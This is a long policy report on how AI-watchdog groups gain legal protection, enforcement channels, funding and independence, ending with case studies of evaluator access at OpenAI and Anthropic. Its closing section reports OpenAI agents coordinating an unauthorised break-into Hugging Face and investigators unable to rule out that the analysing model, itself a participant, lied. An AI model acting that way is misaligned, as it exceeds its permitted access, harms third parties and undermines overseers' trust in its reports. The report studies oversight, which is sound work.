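The European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. An evaluator appointed this way would not need the developer's consent, which would remove one of the main limits on METR and Apollo. It would still need the Commission's consent and might not be free to publish everything it found.

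#### Protection for outside testers

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but a researcher who tries to make it produce dangerous or illegal material may break the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow agreed rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Legislators could make the promise binding on every developer, at almost no cost to the public. Small groups would then spend less on legal advice and could test models without fear of losing access to them.

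A researcher and a criminal may type the same request, for example asking a model for help with a nerve agent, and the company cannot tell from the words alone why they want it. A workable law would therefore need conditions, such as reporting serious flaws to the company before publishing them, and perhaps a university or public body to vouch for researchers. Groups without official connections might then find it hard to qualify.

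American legal protection for researchers is patchy. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover tests for bias. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs. It thought the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own services, which copyright law could not fix.

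#### Public computers

Governments can also give researchers access to computing power. The US National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and has given several hundred projects computing time or other tools. In Britain, researchers can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. California's SB 53 created a body to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the plan depends on funding from the legislature.

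Applying for public computing time takes some staff time, and using it well requires engineers. It is most useful for studying open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Outsiders cannot use it to examine the inner workings of a model that a developer keeps on its own servers.

### Complaints and the staff to read them

Groups can report a breach of the AI Act without a seat or a data agreement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, describes three channels to the AI Office. Any person or organisation can complain about matters that the Office alone supervises. Companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and people who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially.

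A complaint is easy to send, but gathering the evidence may take months. Homo Digitalis waited more than five years for a ruling on its complaint about the Greek police. Complainants may never learn what happened to their complaint, so Iwańska and colleagues advised groups to demand that authorities reply. National authorities handle many other complaints, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

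A small group may do better by taking its suspicions about a company to a national human-rights body. Article 77 of the AI Act lets designated bodies of this kind demand a company's documents when they need them for their work, so they can check what the group suspects. The group has to do little more than write a well-researched letter, but this approach depends on governments having designated the right bodies.

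Complaints matter more than usual in an enforcement system this small. The EU unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had earlier told the Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Scientific Panel's November meeting covered evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Splitting 36 people evenly among those five subjects would put about seven on each.

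Eight think tanks and dozens of experts want 160 staff working on the EU AI Act by 2030, more than four times the present number, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech technology site. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 in the EU AI Office's compliance and safety units alone. It puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK's AI institute started with, and says at least two of the Office's staff had left for that institute. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (November 2025) reported plans to hire 53 more people, but these were to take on extra duties.

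Because the AI Office has so few staff, AI Founders expects its officials to act mainly on tips and complaints instead of checking companies systematically. A group that sends a well-documented complaint could therefore influence which cases the Office takes up. Companies can also complain about each other, and they have more lawyers than these groups do. More staff would make the Office less dependent on complaints from either.

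### The right to sue

The EU lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once, to stop a practice or win compensation. The AI Act is now on the list of laws they can enforce this way. To bring such cases across borders, an organisation must be nonprofit, independent of business and able to show at least a year of relevant work. noyb won approval in Austria and Ireland in December 2024.

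This is probably the closest the EU comes to the right to sue that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but a small group may have to pay the other side's costs if it loses. In 2025 a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused in fast-track proceedings, and Meta went ahead. The organisation relied on data-protection and competition law, so the ruling is little guide to how courts will apply the AI Act.

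American groups often fail at an earlier stage because they cannot show standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. A company can usually point to the cost of obeying a rule, while a group that wants a stricter rule may have lost nothing measurable. *Solving Standing's Corporate Bias* (Klarman and Dobbs-Allsopp, 2021) suggests that agencies write "standing hooks" into their rules by giving public-interest groups a part in how the rules work. For example, a rule could require AI developers to send their safety reports directly to certain groups. If a later administration abolished the rule, those groups would suffer a specific loss because they would no longer be entitled to the reports.

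The Supreme Court has since made such provisions more important. In 2024 it ruled that doctors and groups opposed to an abortion drug lacked standing, the right to bring a case, to challenge the drug's approval. It also ruled that an organisation cannot create standing by spending its own money to oppose a policy. A right to information is a more promising basis for standing. In 1998 the Court let voters sue over information that they said a campaign-finance law entitled them to see. But Congress created that right, and judges might give less weight to one created by an agency.

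State AI laws have not followed this advice. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicise what it thought was a breach by OpenAI but could not sue. A private right to sue would let groups act when the attorney general did not. It would also invite weak cases, and developers would probably fight it harder than they fought the disclosure rules.

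### Whistleblowers

Employees see far more of what a company does than outsiders can, so they are better placed to check whether it keeps its promises. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

The EU's whistleblower directive forbids employers to punish people who report certain breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If an employer harms a worker who has made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. Workers can go public if the authorities do not act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive also protects colleagues who help, but a campaigner at an outside group may not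 qualify.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, when they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention journalists or campaign groups. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report illegal acts, which leaves a gap when a developer does something dangerous with AI that no law forbids.

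In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill with support from both parties. It would cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and prevent employers from using contracts to remove the protection. A worker who lost a job for reporting a danger could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

These laws cost outside groups nothing, but helping a whistleblower can be expensive. The group needs a safe way to receive documents and a lawyer who knows employment and trade-secret law. Most small groups would do better to refer the person to an organisation that specialises in this work. It is too early to say how often AI workers will use the new protections. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year, which should provide some of the first systematic evidence.

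### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

A company can harm a critic even with a weak lawsuit, because the critic has to pay for lawyers. Such suits are called SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). Most American states have laws against them. California's, which is among the strongest, lets a defendant ask the court to dismiss the case early, and this usually stops the costly exchange of evidence. The company then has to show that it could probably win, and if it cannot, it pays the defendant's legal fees.

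X's lawsuits show how much a group's legal protection can depend on where it is sued. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, partly under the state's anti-SLAPP law, and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. It also sued Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, in federal court in Texas, where the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal cases. Media Matters laid off more than a dozen staff in 2024 and by mid-2025 had reportedly spent about $15 million on lawyers, some of it on government investigations, a sum few groups working on AI could afford.

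Congress could prevent companies from choosing the most convenient court by passing a federal anti-SLAPP law, but several attempts have failed. The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. It requires that courts be able to dismiss clearly unfounded claims early, make the company that sued put up money for the defendant's costs, and penalise abusive lawsuits. It also allows other organisations to support the defendant in court.

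The EU directive applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. If a German company sued a German group in Germany over a purely local matter, the group would have to rely on national law. Britain's 2023 law covers only claims connected with economic crime, so it would rarely help a critic of an AI developer.

Even where anti-SLAPP laws are strong, companies can put pressure on groups in other ways. For example, these laws do little to stop a company from demanding documents from groups that are not party to a lawsuit, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed several nonprofits in 2025.

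## How can foundations and private donors spend well?

Private donors can pay for things that governments rarely will, such as lobbying, protests and lawsuits against ministries. The right kind of gift depends on what a group lacks. Well-known technical research groups mostly lack experienced people, while grassroots campaigns and European digital-rights groups still lack money.

### What the groups are short of

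The main AI safety funders expect to give $1.78 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At $250,000 a year per person, that would employ about 7,100 people, compared with the roughly 1,100 who worked in the field in 2025. That count was probably low, and part of the money pays for computing or for work in later years, but the field still can't hire fast enough to keep up with the increase in funding.

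MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that even organisations with money could not take on many junior researchers, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality of the work falls. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague they know than to a degree or a publication, which makes it harder for capable outsiders to enter the field. Research fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the whole field in 2025.

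Supervisors take time to train. Suppose a field has 100 of them, each supervises three juniors for three years, and half of those juniors then become supervisors. If nobody leaves, the field will have 250 supervisors after three years, which is growth of about 36% a year. Funders expect their giving to grow much faster than that, tripling in one year.

Donors can help with this. The interviewees wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of their fellows so that employers could compare candidates. Some suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship but would produce less research. For policy jobs, they valued placements in congressional offices or government agencies more than projects done in isolation. MATS Research calls its findings impressions, and it has an interest in the subject because it trains researchers and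 asks for donations. But its main finding runs against that interest, since it implies that training more juniors will not help much by itself.

Funders are short of staff too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding people to fill gaps that no good applicant had addressed. Such searches take far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. The paper also describes recruiting founders as part of a grantmaker's job. A donor may therefore achieve more by hiring one good grantmaker than by adding another million dollars to Coefficient's budget.

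Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups have received far too little money compared with the rest of the AI safety field, both charitable money and money that can be spent on lobbying. Gates thinks that underfunded groups get used to scarcity and miss opportunities. Gates also thinks that new money would help most if it arrived within weeks, because volunteers take time to organise and the chance to slow AI down may soon pass.

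Gates founded one of the groups in the article, Humans in Control, and most of the groups wrote their own descriptions, so the article is partly an appeal for funds. It gives donors little help in judging how much a volunteer network achieves. But its argument is plausible, because grassroots groups do not have to compete with laboratories for the few senior researchers, and can probably train a local organiser in months.

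European groups are short of money and certain skills. In European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (2021), interviewees most often wanted more expertise in investigations and in lawsuits meant to set a precedent. The fund, now called the European AI & Society Fund, later studied technical skills with Civitates, another group of donors. *Closing the expertise gap* concludes that EU law relies on civil society to investigate AI products, but that too few organisations can do it. It suggests that the EU use the fees and fines it collects from online platforms to pay for technologists.

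Centre for Future Generations' *Strength in small numbers* adds that most European groups specialise in one technology or one tradition, such as consumer protection, because nobody has funded them to do more. The centre also warns against mistaking the recent wave of coalitions for growth, since they mostly bring together existing organisations.

### Core funding or projects?

Core funding lets a director reassign staff when a law changes. Project grants are easier for a donor to check, but they often cover less than the full cost of the work. For example, a group might run projects with direct costs of €1 million and need another €250,000 for rent, accounting and management. Many EU grants add 7% for such overheads, or €70,000, so the group has to find €180,000 elsewhere. That shortfall can grow as the group wins more projects.

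Long campaigns also need funding that lasts longer than a single project. The Spanish group Civio spent about seven years trying to see the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, and won in the Supreme Court in 2025. Civio's director told the European AI & Society Fund that the fund's support had helped the group take the case that far.

The best evidence on unrestricted money comes from outside AI. The Center for Effective Philanthropy spent three years studying the large gifts of MacKenzie Scott, who lets charities decide how to spend them. Most recipients reported stronger finances, and few feared a collapse when the money ran out. But these were the recipients' own accounts, and Scott had chosen organisations with good records.

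Project funding is a better choice than core funding for an untested group, or for one that does some work the donor cannot support. A donor can fund a project first and move to core funding if the group does it well.

### Charity money or money that may lobby?

A rich American can save about 35 cents in federal income tax for each dollar given to a 501(c)(3), but nothing for a dollar given to a 501(c)(4). A $1 million gift to a 501(c)(4) therefore costs the donor as much as a $1.54 million gift to a 501(c)(3). The 501(c)(4) gift is worth making only if a dollar that can be spent on lobbying is at least 1.54 times as useful as a dollar given to a 501(c)(3).

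Money that can pay for lobbying is scarce. Private foundations and donor-advised funds generally cannot fund a 501(c)(4)'s lobbying. Anthropic's employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, so their new wealth could make charitable money plentiful while lobbying money remains scarce. A donor with cash outside a foundation or donor-advised fund can support work that most of the field's money cannot.

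Spending on elections is a more doubtful use of donors' money. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, gave to both parties because he feared that candidates would stay silent if a rich industry group might attack them. On this view, donations can help by making politicians less afraid to speak, even if they change few votes. But that effect is hard to measure, and the midterm results do not show how large it was.

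### New groups and fast grants

An established group has a record that a donor can check. A new one may fill a gap, but its founder often comes from an existing group, which then loses a supervisor. Donors can limit the risk of funding new groups by giving money in stages. For example, a donor could give five new groups $200,000 each for six months and then give $2 million to the one that did best. That would cost $3 million, compared with $10 million for giving all five $2 million at the start. This approach works only if six months is long enough to show which group is doing best, which is more likely if the groups are building software tools than if they are campaigning to change a law.

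Donors should also decide faster on small grants than on large ones. A bad €10,000 grant wastes little money, while a week's delay can make an emergency grant useless. A $10 million grant can double a group's size, so it is worth spending a few weeks reading accounts, questioning the board and calling people who have worked with the director.

### Spending now or saving

A donor who expects AI shares to crash has a reason to save, because groups would need the money more afterwards. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted had asked Anthropic's Claude, which put the chance at 10%, but that person's own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen also reports a comment that money might be worth much less to the field after such a crash, since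 slower AI progress would also reduce the danger.

These views can be combined. Suppose a dollar spent today does one unit of good, and without a crash it would do only 0.7 units in two years, because governments will have settled many rules by then. If the chance of a crash is p and a dollar spent after a crash does v units, saving is better when (1 − p) × 0.7 + p × v > 1. This requires v to be above 3.7 if the chance of a crash is 10%, but only above 1.7 if it is 30%.

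Reserves that cover a group's first few months of costs probably meet that test, because they prevent sudden layoffs. A large fund kept for an unknown future purpose probably does not, unless the donor thinks a crash is likely. In either case, the savings should not be in AI shares, which would lose value in a crash, just when the groups needed help.

### One large funder or many?

A large funder can hire specialists and approve a whole budget at once, while a group with ten small funders may have to write ten reports. But having several funders helps because they make different mistakes. If each funder has a 60% chance of rejecting a good but unusual project, three who decide independently will all reject it only about 22% of the time.

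The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful one, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will. Having many funders is therefore safer for projects that can do little harm if they fail, such as a textbook, than for something like publishing a new way to attack AI models.

Funders also need different aims, or they will all turn down the same people. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, sets out a plan to fund only projects that might delay or prevent a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so EPIC or Homo Digitalis would have little chance of a grant. Several funding systems try to combine many people's judgement without making each group approach every donor.

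#### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, asks several recommenders to judge each round of applications. They read the proposals and question applicants. Each recommender then enters a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable the first dollar to that applicant would be and how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls.

Software gives each recommender a share of the budget, which the donor can adjust, and simulates their spending. In the simulation, the recommenders take turns giving a small sum to the applicant they value most at that point, counting whatever the others have already given it. The recommenders look at the result, discuss their disagreements and change their curves. Tallinn makes the final decision.

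An example shows whom this favours. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $500,000 each. Both give a legal group 8 points for its first dollar. Ana gives a laboratory 10 points for its first dollar and sees no value in a campaign, while Ben scores those two the other way round. Each score falls by one point for every $100,000 the applicant receives.

Ana's first $200,000 goes to the laboratory and Ben's to the campaign, which brings both scores down to 8. From then on, both recommenders also give to the legal group. The laboratory and the campaign end up with $400,000 each and the legal group with $200,000. If the software had spent the $1 million using the average of the two recommenders' scores, the legal group would have received $440,000 and the others $280,000 each.

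The S-process therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over applicants that everybody likes fairly well. This helps unusual ideas, but it also lets one recommender's mistake waste more money. The discussion is the main safeguard against this. Rounds take months, so the fund also lets a separate set of people approve urgent grants from their own small budgets. Their later budgets depend partly on how well the recommenders rate those grants.

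#### Regranting through Manifund

Manifund is an American charity with a public website for funding projects. According to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, individual regranters have pools of money to direct to listed projects.

A donor gives money to Manifund, which assigns a budget to each regranter, usually someone who knows a particular field. An applicant posts a plan and a budget, or a regranter invites someone to do so. The regranter offers part or all of the money and normally explains the choice publicly. Manifund's staff check that the grant serves a charitable purpose and look for conflicts of interest, then pay. A small project may receive its money within days because no committee has to meet.

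Regranting makes good use of what specialists know about people who have no record yet, but regranters tend to fund people they have met. FAR.AI's regranting programme has a similar limit. It had $12 million from Open Philanthropy, but according to *Grantmaking* it could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacked the staff to evaluate more. A donor who wants to reach outsiders could give some regranters a budget reserved for people they don't know.

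### A pooled fund in Europe

In a pooled fund, several foundations pay into one account and employ a shared staff to choose grants. The leading example in this field is the European AI & Society Fund, which started in 2020 as the European AI Fund. The King Baudouin Foundation, one of ten early supporters, announced the fund's first large set of grants, €1.55 million for 16 organisations.

By 2025 the fund had 17 partners. Seven were American: Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett, Mott, Mozilla, Open Society Foundations and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. The other ten were Adessium, Compagnia di San Paolo, Fondation de France, King Baudouin, Limelight, Luminate, Oak, Porticus, Robert Bosch and Stiftung Mercator. A Dutch lottery foundation later joined with €1 million. The partners raised €10 million in 18 months, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million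 to redirect AI*.

The European AI & Society Fund says that every partner has a seat on a steering committee that helps set its strategy, and that partners can join the groups that select grantees. A team of five runs the programmes, while the Network of European Foundations handles much of the finance and administration (European AI & Society Fund). Through the fund, a foundation with no AI specialist can support the field and learn about it. Hewlett's representative said that taking part had helped the foundation work out how Europe fitted into its own AI grants.

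The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020. It awarded €3.5 million in both 2024 and 2025, and received more than €4.7 million from its partners in 2025. The number of organisations it supported rose from 45 in 2024 to 60 in 2025, and it also supported 14 fellows each year (*Our impact in 2024* and the fund's annual report for 2025). Sharing the same amount among more organisations helps more groups but leaves each with a modest sum.

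In its latest round of renewals, the European AI & Society Fund assessed proposals from 24 grantees, renewed 14 for two years and ended its support for ten. The renewals total €1.8 million, an average of about €64,000 a year for each group, or roughly the cost of one employee. The published amounts range from €77,000 for Civio to €200,000 for a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that works on enforcing technology law. EDRi's €120,000 is about 2% of its office's income over two years. The same amount can matter more to a smaller or less specialised group. The European Disability Forum, which used to rely on digital-rights groups for guidance, now has a full-time AI policy officer.

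Eight of the 14 groups could receive unrestricted money. The other grants support agreed projects, even though the fund favors flexible grants.

In one of its open calls, for work on holding AI users and developers accountable, 325 applicants asked for €46 million, and 15 received a total of €2 million. If each proposal took five working days, the 310 unsuccessful applicants spent 1,550 days applying, or about seven years of one person's work. Asking for a two-page proposal first would save much of that time.

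The proposals also had weaknesses. According to European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, only 44% mentioned a legal framework and 7% dealt with large technology companies' dominance of the AI market. Most were about governments misusing AI. The fund was unsure whether applicants lacked legal expertise or did not yet know the new laws. A donor could find out cheaply by paying for a few days of a lawyer's time before the next round of applications.

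The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* recommends open calls, flexible funding, quick help in emergencies, regular meetings and support for staff under strain. The quick help included €10,000 grants for joint work, which supported the groups opposing facial recognition at Hungary's Pride marches. When the Commission proposed to loosen its technology laws, the fund paid an independent legal academic to identify the provisions that groups should defend. Dozens of organisations could use that analysis instead of each needing their own.

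The last recommendation concerns burnout. In 2025, a record 29 grantees asked for €5,000 grants for learning, development and well-being, and one request in five was for individual well-being at work. These lessons are the fund's assessment of its own choices, and its grantees have good reason to speak well of it. The lesson about open calls has the most support, since 74% of applicants in the accountability round were social-justice organisations that donors interested in technology might never have approached.

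A group rejected by a pooled fund may also lose access to 17 foundations at once, though each partner can still make grants of its own. In its *Strategy 2026-2030*, the European AI & Society Fund promises a wider range of funders and a continued mix of flexible and targeted grants. Its newest programme offers €2 million for changing how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives, with up to €150,000 for each organisation (European AI & Society Fund's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme*).

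### Paying for journalism

Reporters can find things that neither researchers nor lobbyists would, as they did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other ambitious reporting on AI, according to Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. That would pay 80 reporters for one year at $125,000 each, including expenses. Many newspapers cannot afford a specialist who has time to read safety reports and court filings.

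When donors fund reporting on AI, readers will want to know whether the money affects the coverage. Donors can reduce the risk that it does by paying for a post for two or three years, leaving the choice of stories to the editors, and letting the newsroom publish the terms. They should also expect some of the reporting to embarrass groups they support.

### Dividing $10 million

Suppose an American donor has $10 million in cash outside a charitable account and cares about both catastrophic risk and people's rights. The three possible recipients are a research group with 40 staff and several large funders, a European rights network with an income of $3 million a year, and a 501(c)(4) with a budget of $5 million that lobbies for audits of frontier developers. An employee costs $250,000 a year in the United States and $125,000 in Europe.

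| Recipient | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | $2 million over two years | Four senior researchers who also supervise |
| European rights network | $3 million over four years | Core funding, enough for six lawyers or policy staff |
| 501(c)(4) | $3 million over two years | Six advocates in state legislatures |
| Reserve | $2 million | Emergencies at any of the three |

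The research group gets the least because other funders are likely to support it. The $2 million would let the group take on 12 more people if each of the four senior researchers supervised three juniors paid by other donors. If the group could not find suitable senior researchers, the donor should give it nothing for now.

The network would get $750,000 a year, which is only 20% of its enlarged income, so it could survive if the donor left. The grant would last four years because cases and complaints under the AI Act will be slow. A much larger grant to the Brussels office would make it dependent on the donor, so any extra money should go to groups in countries where the network has no members.

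The 501(c)(4) gets $3 million because few other donors can pay for its lobbying. If AI shares crashed and the group lost 64% of its income, or $3.2 million a year, the $2 million reserve would replace the loss for seven and a half months, long enough to look for other donors or make cuts gradually. The donor should keep the reserve in cash or government bonds, outside a donor-advised fund so that the money could still pay for lobbying.

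The donor could save up to $1.75 million in federal income tax on the gifts to the research group and the network by sending the European money through an American charity that makes grants abroad. Adding that saving to the reserve could nearly double it.

Different assumptions would change the split. If the $10 million were already in a donor-advised fund, the 501(c)(4)'s share would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to journalism or policy research. A donor who put the chance of a crash at 30% might keep $4 million in reserve. One who expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 would have little use for a four-year grant and might give most of the money to the 501(c)(4) at once. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination by existing systems could leave out the research group.

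### Judging the results

Donors often rely on what grantees tell them. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* found that all its grantees had significantly increased their capacity, based on the grantees' own reports. Such reports are useful, but groups that want their funding renewed will rarely report that a grant had no effect.

Donors can evaluate their spending better if, before each grant, they and the group write down what they expect to happen with and without the money, and how likely each outcome is. For a campaign, they could estimate the chance that a bill passes and list the exact amendments the group wants. After the vote, they can see which predictions were wrong. One bill proves little, but 30 such predictions would show whether a donor regularly overestimates what campaigns achieve.

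Funders with many applicants could also use lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation already draws lots when it cannot separate research proposals on merit. If a fund had 30 proposals of about equal quality and money for 15, it could choose at random and compare the funded and unfunded groups three years later. With so few groups, only a large difference would be convincing, such as 12 of the funded groups still working on AI compared with five of the others. Grassroots funders could pay for organisers in ten of 20 similar congressional districts, chosen at random, and check whether representatives there were more likely to take a public position on AI than those in the other ten.

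Donors should choose measures of success that fit the work they fund. They can ask whether other laboratories use a researcher's method, how many of a supervisor's juniors later run their own projects, and whether a regulator acted on a group's complaint. Counting meetings, reports or newspaper mentions is easier but encourages groups to produce more of them. Donors also have to decide when to assess results. A donor who demanded a visible result every year would probably have stopped supporting Civio's case long before it reached the Supreme Court.

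## Can the groups stay independent and withstand political attack?

An AI company can influence its critics by paying them, deciding what they may see, or offering their staff better jobs. A government can threaten their tax status, prosecute them, or attack their reputation. A safeguard against one of these pressures often doesn't protect against another. METR, for example, takes no fees from the companies it tests, but it still needs their consent to look inside them.

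### Company money

The best evidence on how industry money affects research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). So if half of the other studies favoured a product, about two-thirds of the manufacturer-funded studies would.

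Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups on most standard measures of quality. The bias probably enters in ways those measures miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak alternative. A reader who checks only whether a study was done properly would not notice it.

Tobacco is a more extreme case. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest. The gap does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have chosen authors who already agreed with them, but choosing authors that way misleads the public just as much.

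Research on AI has produced nothing as precise as the medical figures. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. It did not test whether the money affected their conclusions. The medical figures may also be a poor guide to AI evaluation, because a manufacturer nearly always wants its drug to do well in a trial, whereas an AI company may not mind hearing that its model is alarmingly capable.

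METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in its investigation at OpenAI. METR could have paid for this itself, since it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But OpenAI also gave it two things ordinary customers cannot buy: the ability to process up to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute, and a version of a model without the usual safeguards.

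Money can also come from a competitor of the company under review. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before, though nothing public suggests that it controls the startup. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses this example to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

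### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, released a test called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write its several hundred very hard problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

Epoch only then disclosed, in a note added to its paper, that OpenAI had paid for the test. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

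No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken its promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. That model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But in December nobody outside OpenAI could rule out cheating. If Epoch had named its funder in November and kept the solutions to itself, the same payment would have caused much less suspicion.

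### Access that a company controls

Two investigations in 2026 show what happens when the company under examination lets the investigators in.

| | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Research speed at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in free use of models | None, but free use of models |
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | About 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks |
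| Limits | Seven agreed questions | Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Withheld from the public | All but 30 quotations of the models' reasoning, and some numbers | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Published | 26 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

#### The attack on Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Six resembled questions METR had already published as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question is reasonable, but its answer is the most likely of the seven to serve as an excuse.

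The agreement left out the questions a regulator would probably have started with: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records of what individual agents had done, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimate that these records cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board where the agents coordinated. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

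The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. Sol had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that Sol lied but could not rule that out.

The resulting report ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they did not vouch for it.

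A footnote in METR's report contains the most direct evidence of how access to AI companies affects an evaluator. METR depends on good relations with these companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It admits that this concern influenced its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few organisations would have volunteered this, but readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

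#### Research speed at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or three times as fast.

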